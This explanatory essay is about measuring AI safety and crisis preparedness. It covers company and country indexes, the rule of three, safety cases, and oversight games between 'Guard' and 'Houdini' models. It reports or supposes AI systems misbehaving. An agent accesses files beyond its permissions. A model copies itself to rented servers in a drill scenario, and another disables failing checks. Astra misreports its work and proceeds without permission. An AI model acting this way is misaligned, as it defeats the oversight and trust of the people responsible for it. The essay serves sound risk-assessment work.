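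Small changes between editions are just as hard to interpret. The Independent reported that no company had scored above a D on existential safety in the previous edition, and the top grade is now a D+. If four reviewers graded the domain, one of them could have caused the whole improvement by raising a company's grade from D to C+, which would raise its average by about a third of a point. Outsiders can't check this because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer for the new edition.

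The index is better at showing which safeguards companies lack. Four of the nine companies have published no safety framework of their own, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. These facts are useful even to a reader who doesn't trust the panel's judgement. The reviewers' comments are also more useful than the letter grades for deciding what a company should fix. The reviewers complain that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

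Companies' records often differed from their policies where the reviewers could compare the two. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not treat whistleblowers as their policies promised. Meta's policy was reasonable, but the company had actively enforced an agreement that forbids someone to criticise it. An engineer at Meta deciding whether to report a dangerous test result will probably pay more attention to that enforcement than to the policy.

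### Ready to adopt AI

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) compares the main indexes that rate countries. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates 188 countries on their governments' capacity to use AI, under the headings of government, technology and data infrastructure. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) rates 174 countries on economic preparedness, which it judges by digital infrastructure, human capital (roughly, the skills of the workforce) and regulation.

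These measures are sensible for a minister who wants clinics to use AI to read scans, but less useful for working out what happens if the AI fails in every clinic on the same morning. Suppose one country has fast networks and thousands of engineers, and its hospitals, tax office and courts all depend on the same few models. Its neighbour has slower networks and fewer engineers, but its hospitals practise working on paper twice a year and its cybersecurity agency is staffed at night. The first country would rank far higher on an index of adoption, but it would also have more to lose from a bad failure and might take longer to recover.

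Some of what these indexes count would help in a crisis. Engineers can investigate a failure, and a country with strong regulation may have the legal power to order a company to shut a model down. But a score that combines regulation with networks and skills can rise without anyone gaining that power. An assessor who cites one of these indexes should separately report any items that concern severe harm.

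Rost objects instead that all these indexes treat AI as a tool, and that none measures whether a society is prepared for the possibility that an AI system could suffer. His own index does, and the United Kingdom ranks first of 31 jurisdictions with only 49 points out of 100. The scores are rough because language models helped produce them, but they illustrate how much a country's readiness score depends on what an index is designed to measure.

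### An index that met its emergency

One could argue for building an index of preparedness for severe harm. Public health specialists had one before COVID-19, and the pandemic tested it within months.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, for their health systems, for their compliance with international norms, and for political and other risks. The researchers relied on public information, much of it laws, plans and official reports. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

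By the end of 2020, both countries had among the highest COVID-19 death rates in the rich world. New Zealand, which the index had ranked 35th, had recorded 25 deaths. The United States had ranked first for detecting outbreaks, but in February 2020 most of its public laboratories could not use the test kits from the national health agency because they were faulty.

A few countries could be exceptions, so researchers compared the scores with outcomes across many countries. In 2020 Tess Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had *more* cases and deaths. Najmul Haider and colleagues found that high scores were not associated with faster detection or fewer deaths.

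Two things could make those comparisons misleading. Poor countries tend to have low scores, and many of them also have young populations, who are less likely to die of COVID-19, and incomplete records of deaths. To see how much this can matter, take two imaginary countries:

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Reported deaths per million | 2,000 | 300 |
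| Share of deaths recorded | All | One in four |
| Actual deaths per million | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Expected deaths per million, given its ages | 2,160 | 592 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected | 0.93 | 2.03 |

The expected figures assume the death rates of a third, reference country, which are 0.2 per 1,000 people under 65 and 10 per 1,000 people over 65. The younger country did nearly seven times better on reported deaths, but about twice as badly after both corrections.

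Jorge Ledesma and colleagues made corrections of this kind in 2023 and found that the sign reversed. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths than expected for their age structure, even after accounting for income. This is the best evidence in the index's favour, but several of the researchers had helped to make the index. The corrections also depend on estimates of unrecorded deaths, and the relationship held with one set but not with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

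Other careful studies found little evidence that the index predicted how well countries coped. Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that it didn't, even when they looked only at members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries with older populations and fairly complete death records. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, which also allowed for age and missed infections, found no meaningful link between the scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. People's trust in their government and in each other was a better predictor of low infection rates.

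The index may have measured something that helped, but its top rankings were a poor guide to which countries would do well. The 2021 index again ranked the United States first, which is defensible as a measure of laboratories, staff and plans but hard to defend as a forecast.

The United Kingdom's government had better evidence of the country's preparedness than the index did. In October 2016 it held Exercise Cygnus, a drill in which officials and local services responded to a simulated influenza pandemic. The report on the drill concluded that the country's preparations could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government did not publish the report until 2020, so it could not have informed the index's ranking of the country as second in the world.

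### Starting from the tasks

Cygnus was itself flawed because it was a drill for influenza. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. They think governments are making the same mistake with AI when they rank risks by likelihood and prepare for those at the top.

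Their alternative, published in August 2026, begins with what a government would have to be able to do. They first collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they describe each class by three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. American planners in the 2000s had no such rule, and 12 of their 15 national scenarios were about terrorism.

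Next they list capabilities. Each one is an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power", which means being able to cut off the computers that a dangerous system runs on. For every scenario, raters answer three questions about each capability:

- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, with no special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

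Finally, they rate how much the capability would help and how much damage using it would do, each on a three-point scale. They rate these separately because some measures, such as shutting down a large part of the internet, would be both effective and very harmful.

A government can then choose a rule for which capabilities to build first. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help at least somewhat without doing severe damage. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under this rule. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which a capability would change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a model already in use in 32 percent. Most of the other rules ranked the capabilities in much the same order as the no-regret rule. If that holds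 up, ministers could start work before they agree on how likely each disaster is.

These results are very provisional. The researchers listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice, and they did the rating themselves. They say they don't hold the rankings strongly. They asked what a generally competent government would need, and left it to others to find out what each country actually has.

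Even so, two of the findings show what an ordinary index would miss. The raters judged that governments could readily improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. Suppose a country has a 90 percent chance of managing each of those 12 tasks, and the chances are independent. An index that averaged them would give the country 90 out of 100, but the country's chance of managing all 12 would be 0.9 to the 12th power, or about 28 percent.

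Independence is a rough assumption. A government that is good at one of these tasks is probably good at others, which would raise the figure. But the figure would have to be much higher for 90 out of 100 to be a fair description.

The UK already tests its emergency response in a similar way. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its 2026 assessment covered all 23 national response capabilities, and for the first time a team tried to find flaws in it. But the government's risk register lists AI as a slow, chronic problem, and no department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would need.

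### Eighty-four days

Some tasks already have a record. On 18 June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The Australian government therefore heard about it 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on when in August it did, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Even if OpenAI had reported it the day it found out, the government would have waited at least 44 days. A company can shorten the first delay by monitoring its agents better, and the second by giving somebody the duty and the authority to report.

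Legal deadlines for reporting are much shorter. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", and New York will give them 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But critical incidents include only events such as a loss of control of a model that injures somebody, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model reaching files it wasn't supposed to access probably wouldn't qualify. These laws also have developers report to American authorities, so Australia had to rely on the company's own judgment about what it should report.

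The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence fifteen days before the incident and had already recorded this gap, noting that OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body. The note was part of one indicator among ten, and OpenAI got a B− for information sharing as a whole, so nobody could have seen the gap from the grade.

One case can't establish how quickly OpenAI usually reports, and the company may have changed its procedures since. Records also make institutions look faster than they are, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. Still, an 84-day delay is stronger evidence of how the company behaves than a policy promising prompt notice would have been.

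### A worked example: a model gets out

A government is deciding whether to let a developer use a powerful new model internally, with access to the company's servers. The assessor uses a scenario mentioned by Mengesha and colleagues, in which the model copies itself to computers it has rented from a cloud provider. She adds that the provider is in another country.

She sets the deadlines by working backwards from the point at which shutting down one provider's machines would no longer be enough. Engineers advise her that the copy would need about 24 hours to get money, rent more machines and copy itself again. Within that time, the company has to notice and report, an agency has to take charge, and the provider has to act. Investigators can take only slightly longer to trace the damage, because whoever the copy has attacked needs a warning.

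The ratings are "met", "missed" and "no evidence". A written policy, law or plan counts as no evidence, however good it is. The country and the results are invented.

| Task, with the deadline counted from the moment the copy leaves | On paper | In a drill or a real incident | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The company notices, by hour 2 | A monitoring policy | Testers secretly moved a dummy file as large as the model out of the network. Staff noticed after 70 minutes | Met |
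| 2. The company tells the government, by hour 4 | A promise of "immediate" notice | In the same drill the call came at hour 11, because two executives had to approve it | Missed |
| 3. One agency takes charge and orders a shutdown, within 4 hours of the call | A plan naming the agency | The agency issued a practice order 3 hours after the call | Met |
| 4. The foreign provider stops the machines and preserves the evidence, by hour 24 | A treaty on legal assistance | Nobody has tried | No evidence |
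| 5. Investigators look for other copies and warn the victims, by hour 72 | A team and a budget | After a real break-in last year, the team took 19 days to list the organisations affected | Missed |

Someone who rated the documents would give this country five out of five. A rater who looks at performance finds that it met two deadlines, missed two and has never tried task 4. She shouldn't report this as 40 percent, because the copy stays free if any of the first four tasks fails. She concludes that the country isn't prepared for this scenario and that the company shouldn't yet give the model this kind of access.

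The table also shows that the late call is the first thing to fix. It pushed the shutdown order back to hour 14, which leaves a foreign company ten hours to obey an order it has never seen before. The developer can fix this in a week by letting the engineer on duty call the agency without asking anyone, and then repeating the drill. Task 4 will take longer because it needs another government's agreement. Until then, the developer could rule out the worst case another way, such as by cutting the model's servers off from the internet and having testers try to get a file out.

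Officials may object that drills are expensive and embarrassing, and that a failed one reveals the country's weaknesses to enemies. Drills do cost money, though this one needed only one dummy file, a few dozen people and a day. To reduce the security risk, a government can give the detailed results to a few trusted reviewers and publish only the ratings. If it keeps everything secret, as the UK did with Cygnus, outsiders will keep rating the plans instead of the results of drills.

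A better objection is that people can learn to pass drills. A company that knows the date will have its best engineers at their desks, and an agency that always rehearses the same escape will get good at handling that one. The testers should therefore keep the date secret and change the scenario each time.

Changing the scenario also helps testers rate preparedness for consequences that nobody has foreseen. If the next drill is about a stranger using the model to grow a pathogen, task 4 no longer applies and the police and hospitals have new tasks, but the company still has to notice the problem and call somebody, and an agency still has to answer and take charge. In one drill out of three, the testers could give neither side any description of the emergency and measure how long the right people take to start talking to each other.

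## Working out what the evidence can rule out

Suppose testers give a new model 1,000 tasks and it never fails in the way they are worried about. This result rules out failure rates above a certain level, which is higher than most people expect. It doesn't show that the model will never fail that way in use, as many people would conclude.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the model's chance of failing on any one task. If the tasks are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next, the probability that the model completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

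Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest rate *p* they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

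If a model completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, we can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A model that fails an average of three times in every 1,000 tasks would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. If twenty companies each tested such a model, at least one would probably have a perfect score to publish.

To rule out a failure rate worse than one in a million, testers need about three million tasks without a failure. A single failure in *n* tasks raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so they would then need about 4.7 million tasks in total. They also have to restart the count whenever the developers change the model, because the earlier tasks tested a different version.

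### Cars and flight computers

Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites from their study.

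Just to show that self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers, a hundred of them would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, they would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, they would need about 435 million miles, or twenty years. By then the company would have replaced the software many times. Some of the claims that Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles to test. They concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

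Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. He thinks the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

Aircraft engineers had already faced the same problem. Regulators want a failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure. A thousand flight computers running side by side would need more than 340 years.

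In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered models that extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but these also required far too much testing.

When two teams write the same program separately, the benefit of this redundancy depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they do, and each fails on one input in 100,000, both should fail on the same input only once in 10 billion. But programmers often go wrong on the same difficult cases, and an experimenter could confirm independence at such low rates only by doing the enormous amount of testing that the second version was meant to avoid. The same objection applies when a company uses one AI model to monitor another, especially if it trained both on much the same text.

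In 1993 Strigini and Bev Littlewood put the limit more simply. If testers begin with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood says that the levels of reliability anyone can claim scientifically are "relatively modest".

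Measurement can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. He accepts that quantifying reliability won't always be practical. With AI, it is most practical for failures that are common and do little harm. For example, a company can easily establish that its model misspells fewer than one in a thousand customers' names.

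### Why general AI is harder to test

A driverless car at least has one job. With general AI, each assumption behind the rule of three is harder to meet.

Suppose the testers write 50 situations and run the model 20 times in each, which gives 1,000 results. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the situation, the 20 runs in each are close to one trial repeated. The test then contains about 50 independent trials, and the limit is 6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Few published scores come with an estimate of how many independent trials they are based on.

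The rule also assumes that the tasks in the test resemble the tasks in use. Attackers look for whatever the testers left out, so their requests are nothing like a random sample. Some models can recognise a test, as Astra often did. People also give a new model longer and stranger work than its makers had time to try.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. Staff using it inside the company saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not caught. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored access for a limited group. The clean results from the earlier tests may still have been accurate for shorter tasks.

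One further problem is that, at scale, even a low failure rate can produce many failures. If the failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, a product that handles 10 million requests a day could fail up to 30,000 times a day. Even three million trials without a failure would not rule out ten failures a day.

Some harms also don't occur in any single trial. If 500 banks use the same model to decide who gets a loan, each decision may be defensible on its own, but an applicant whom the model rejects at one bank will get the same answer at the other 499. Human loan officers would have disagreed, and one of them might have approved the loan. Testers who check individual decisions would never record a failure. To find this harm, they would need to study a lending market in which the banks share a model, and that market won't exist until the banks adopt it.

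### The chance that the argument is wrong

Testing can hardly ever show that a risk is as small as one in a million, so anyone who claims a risk is that small must be relying on an argument, perhaps from physics, the design of the system or a chain of smaller test results.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. Then

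P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A report on a dangerous technology usually gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw in the argument at one in 1,000. She thinks catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts its chance in that case at one in 1,000 too. The chance of both a flaw and a catastrophe is then one in a million. Adding the chance of a sound argument and a catastrophe, which is just under one in a billion, brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

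Nearly all of that total comes from the second product, so a more precise calculation barely helps. Refining the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion lowers the total by about a tenth of one percent, while halving the chance of a flaw, perhaps by paying a rival team to check the work, lowers it by almost half.

Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Most of these errors were harmless, and physicists may be more careful than medical researchers. Still, an assessor who claims an error rate of one in a million would have to explain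 how she achieved it.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactivity. The theory may be right but the model built from it may leave something out. Or the model may be fine but the arithmetic or code may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

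The main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took around 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the analysis had about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the risk it was estimating.

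The safety case for the collider had a flaw. It rested partly on the survival of the Earth, the Moon and the stars through billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held, but the experts who relied on the original argument had not known that it needed correcting.

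One of the physicists who analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A figure that small is negligible beside any realistic chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed. The safety analysis was more helpful in giving three arguments in sequence, because independent arguments are less likely to all be wrong. First, black holes from the collider should evaporate. If they didn't, known physics suggests that they couldn't shed their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If both of those arguments failed, any dangerous kind of black hole would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago, but those stars have survived.

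People have objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. That reply doesn't apply to general AI, because people can describe several plausible mechanisms and developers have already seen small versions of some of them.

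Another objection, that more uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it, holds for estimates near 50 percent but not for very small ones. If an estimate is one in a billion, almost any error will have made it too low.

### Trinity and Castle Bravo

Two calculations from the American nuclear weapons programme show how differently such arguments can turn out.

In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Physicists on the bomb project compared the two rates and found that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion supplied it. They exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation a year later, they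 still recommended more work on it, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

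The difference probably comes from what each argument had to establish. Talent and care don't explain it, because both groups included some of the best physicists in the world and knew that mistakes could kill people. The Trinity argument only had to show that one quantity was larger than another at every temperature, so an error smaller than the gap between them would have made no difference. The Castle Bravo designers needed a complete list of the reactions that mattered, and omitting one made their prediction wrong.

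Two cases can't prove a rule. The choice of cases is also biased, because if the Trinity calculation had been wrong, no one would have survived to make the comparison.

An assessor can still ask whether an argument about AI resembles the Trinity calculation or the Castle Bravo prediction. Suppose someone argues that a model can't lose more than $500 because its account holds $500 and the bank won't lend to it. That argument is like the Trinity calculation, since it doesn't depend on what the model tries to do. An argument that the model is safe because we have tested it for every dangerous thing it might do is like the Castle Bravo prediction.

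### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark and colleagues want AI developers to make a calculation like the one made before the Trinity nuclear test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people will lose control of superintelligent AI, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story that Engels and colleagues call apocryphal, Compton supported the Trinity test because he and others had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. A 1959 magazine interview gave the figure as 3 in a million. This tenfold difference should probably make people cautious about the constant.

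Engels and colleagues took a first step towards estimating it by having language models play games against each other. A weaker model, the Guard, tries to supervise a stronger one, the Houdini, which tries to evade that supervision. In one game, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In another, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and a third language model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeds. The other two games are the party game Mafia and a debate in front of a judge.

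They score each player on the Elo scale from chess. If the Guard's score is *E*(G) and the Houdini's is *E*(H), the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(H) − *E*(G))/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how the score in each game rises with a model's general ability. They used these lines to calculate how well people could supervise a much stronger model in stages, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next supervisor once it has passed. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

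When the final model was 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, the best arrangement of stages succeeded in 51.7 percent of debates, 13.5 percent of Mafia games, 10 percent of searches for hidden flaws and 9.4 percent of escape stories. A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates, so the debate result is barely better than chance, even though it is much higher than the others.

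If the company has to repeat the exercise, the risk accumulates. When each yearly round carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after about six and a half years.

The inputs are far weaker than those of the nuclear physicists. The measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The Houdinis misbehave because researchers prompt them to. The hidden flaws are often obvious to a human reader, and playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping. Most importantly, the physicists had a theory connecting their measurements to the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable theory connecting a game of Mafia to the control of superintelligence. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the method would estimate the real probability only when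 researchers apply it to realistic settings.

The reason for estimating the chance of losing control of AI is that experts disagree about it so widely. Yann LeCun thinks it is negligible, Dario Amodei put it at 10 to 20 percent in 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate treats loss of control as the default outcome. With success rates in the games between 9 and 52 percent, an error in the argument could move the estimate far in either direction, so the estimate rules out neither LeCun's view nor Hinton's.

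The games are more useful for comparing methods of supervision. In the search for hidden flaws, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, while in debates it helped the judge but hardly helped the debaters. Other things being equal, a company should prefer methods in which extra ability helps the supervisor more, as in debate, because they should get better as models improve.

### Evidence besides counting

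Knowing how something works can replace many trials. Engineers know how steel behaves, so they can calculate the load a bridge can carry, build in a margin and test the bridge a few times instead of sending three million lorries over it.

The company wants to give 20,000 programming tasks a night to the hypothetical model that switches off a failing check in 1 of every 2,000. Its engineers retrain the model, which then completes 10,000 test tasks without disabling a check. At the old rate, they would have expected five failures, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than 1 percent, so the retraining almost certainly helped. But by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or six a night. To show that the model disables no more than one check a month, the engineers would need 1.8 million test tasks without a failure.

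The engineers could instead move the checks to a separate computer that the model cannot write to. If this works as designed, the model can't disable any of them. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a flaw in this setup at 1 in 100. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, the risk per task is at most 0 × 0.99 + 0.0003 × 0.01, or 3 in a million. To support that figure by testing alone, they would have needed a million clean tasks, and they ran 10,000.

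That average comes to one disabled check every 17 nights, but the actual number is either zero, if there is no hole, or could be six every night, if there is one. An engineer who compares the checks each morning would soon find out which. The 1 in 100 is a judgement and the weak point of the estimate, so she should also show the result with 1 in 10.

Testers can also go looking for failures. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that a safeguard has a serious flaw, and that a team of skilled attackers would find such a flaw four times out of five. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17 percent. A thousand routine tasks might hardly have changed it, because routine tasks seldom trigger such a flaw. The company can check the four-in-five figure by planting flaws and counting how many the team finds, although planted flaws are probably easier to find than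 real ones.

OpenAI now does some testing of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet from the closed system where it trains new models, or to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The result applies only to attackers of that strength.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines all of these kinds of evidence. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

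The author starts with a claim, such as "this model will not copy itself off our servers during training". She divides it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. One claim might be that the servers have no route to the internet, and another that staff would notice a large transfer of data. Readers can then challenge a specific part of the argument instead of the whole conclusion, and they can see which parts rest on tests, which on mechanisms and which on somebody's opinion.

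The method can fail badly. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had treated the exercise as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Their safety case looked like an analysis but in effect relied on that record, and they missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

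On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers produce this kind of documentation before starting or continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

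Some of the measures described in 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* would make it harder to write a safety case as carelessly as the Nimrod's. Someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. If nobody responds to a serious alarm in time, training pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole.

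These rules reduce P(not *A*), the chance of a flaw that nobody has noticed. They don't remove the shared assumptions of people who work for the same company and want the same run to go ahead. In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo Research will assess: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

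These claims are not equally strong, and one of them depends on another. "No model has tried" means only that nobody has seen a model try, so it is only as strong as the claim that monitors would notice. Monitors can now read less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessors', which weakens both claims. An assessor who counted them as two separate pieces of evidence would repeat the mistake that Butler and Finelli warned about with two versions of a program.

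A safety case also goes out of date as models improve, so someone has to decide when to redo it. OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without crossing a threshold that would force its developers to redo the safety case.

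### Is unreadiness easier to establish?

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own internal tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without permission. Those results were enough to show that the model wasn't ready for release, though good results on the same tests would not have been enough to show that it was ready.

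Suppose the standard is no more than one serious failure in a million tasks. A model that met this standard would have about a 0.1 percent chance of a serious failure in 1,000 tasks, so one such failure is strong evidence that the model doesn't meet it. Showing that a model does meet the standard would take three million tasks without a serious failure.

How much harder it is to show readiness than unreadiness depends on how strict the standard is. If a company only needs the model to produce a usable draft nine times in ten, 29 good drafts in a row are enough to rule out a worse rate, and seven bad ones out of 29 are enough to show that the model falls short. Either conclusion takes the same afternoon's work. Readiness is much harder to show when the standard concerns rare and severe failures, which matter most for general AI.

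A verdict of "not ready" can also be mistaken. If one test in 1,000 is faulty and records a failure whatever the model does, a perfect model will appear to fail about once in 1,000 tasks. Somebody has to check that each failure was real and would have mattered outside the test. When Astra attacked outside targets in a simulated exercise, the testers couldn't say whether it had realised that nobody would get hurt. But people can at least examine a failure, repeat it and argue about its cause, which they can't do with one that hasn't happened yet.

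The failures of GPT-6.1 Astra also counted only against releasing that version, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

People sometimes support a verdict of "not ready" by pointing to the stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning seriously. Critics reply that anyone could then block anything by inventing a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument seems right as a reason to investigate, but higher stakes don't make a warning more likely to be true, so an assessor should keep her estimate of the danger separate from her view of how much danger is acceptable.

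The paper's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. They based this on damaged seals from earlier flights and their knowledge of how rubber behaves, and had no large trials to cite. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that managers had wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, rather than proof that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven astronauts. If managers had required proof of safety, the same evidence would have stopped the launch.

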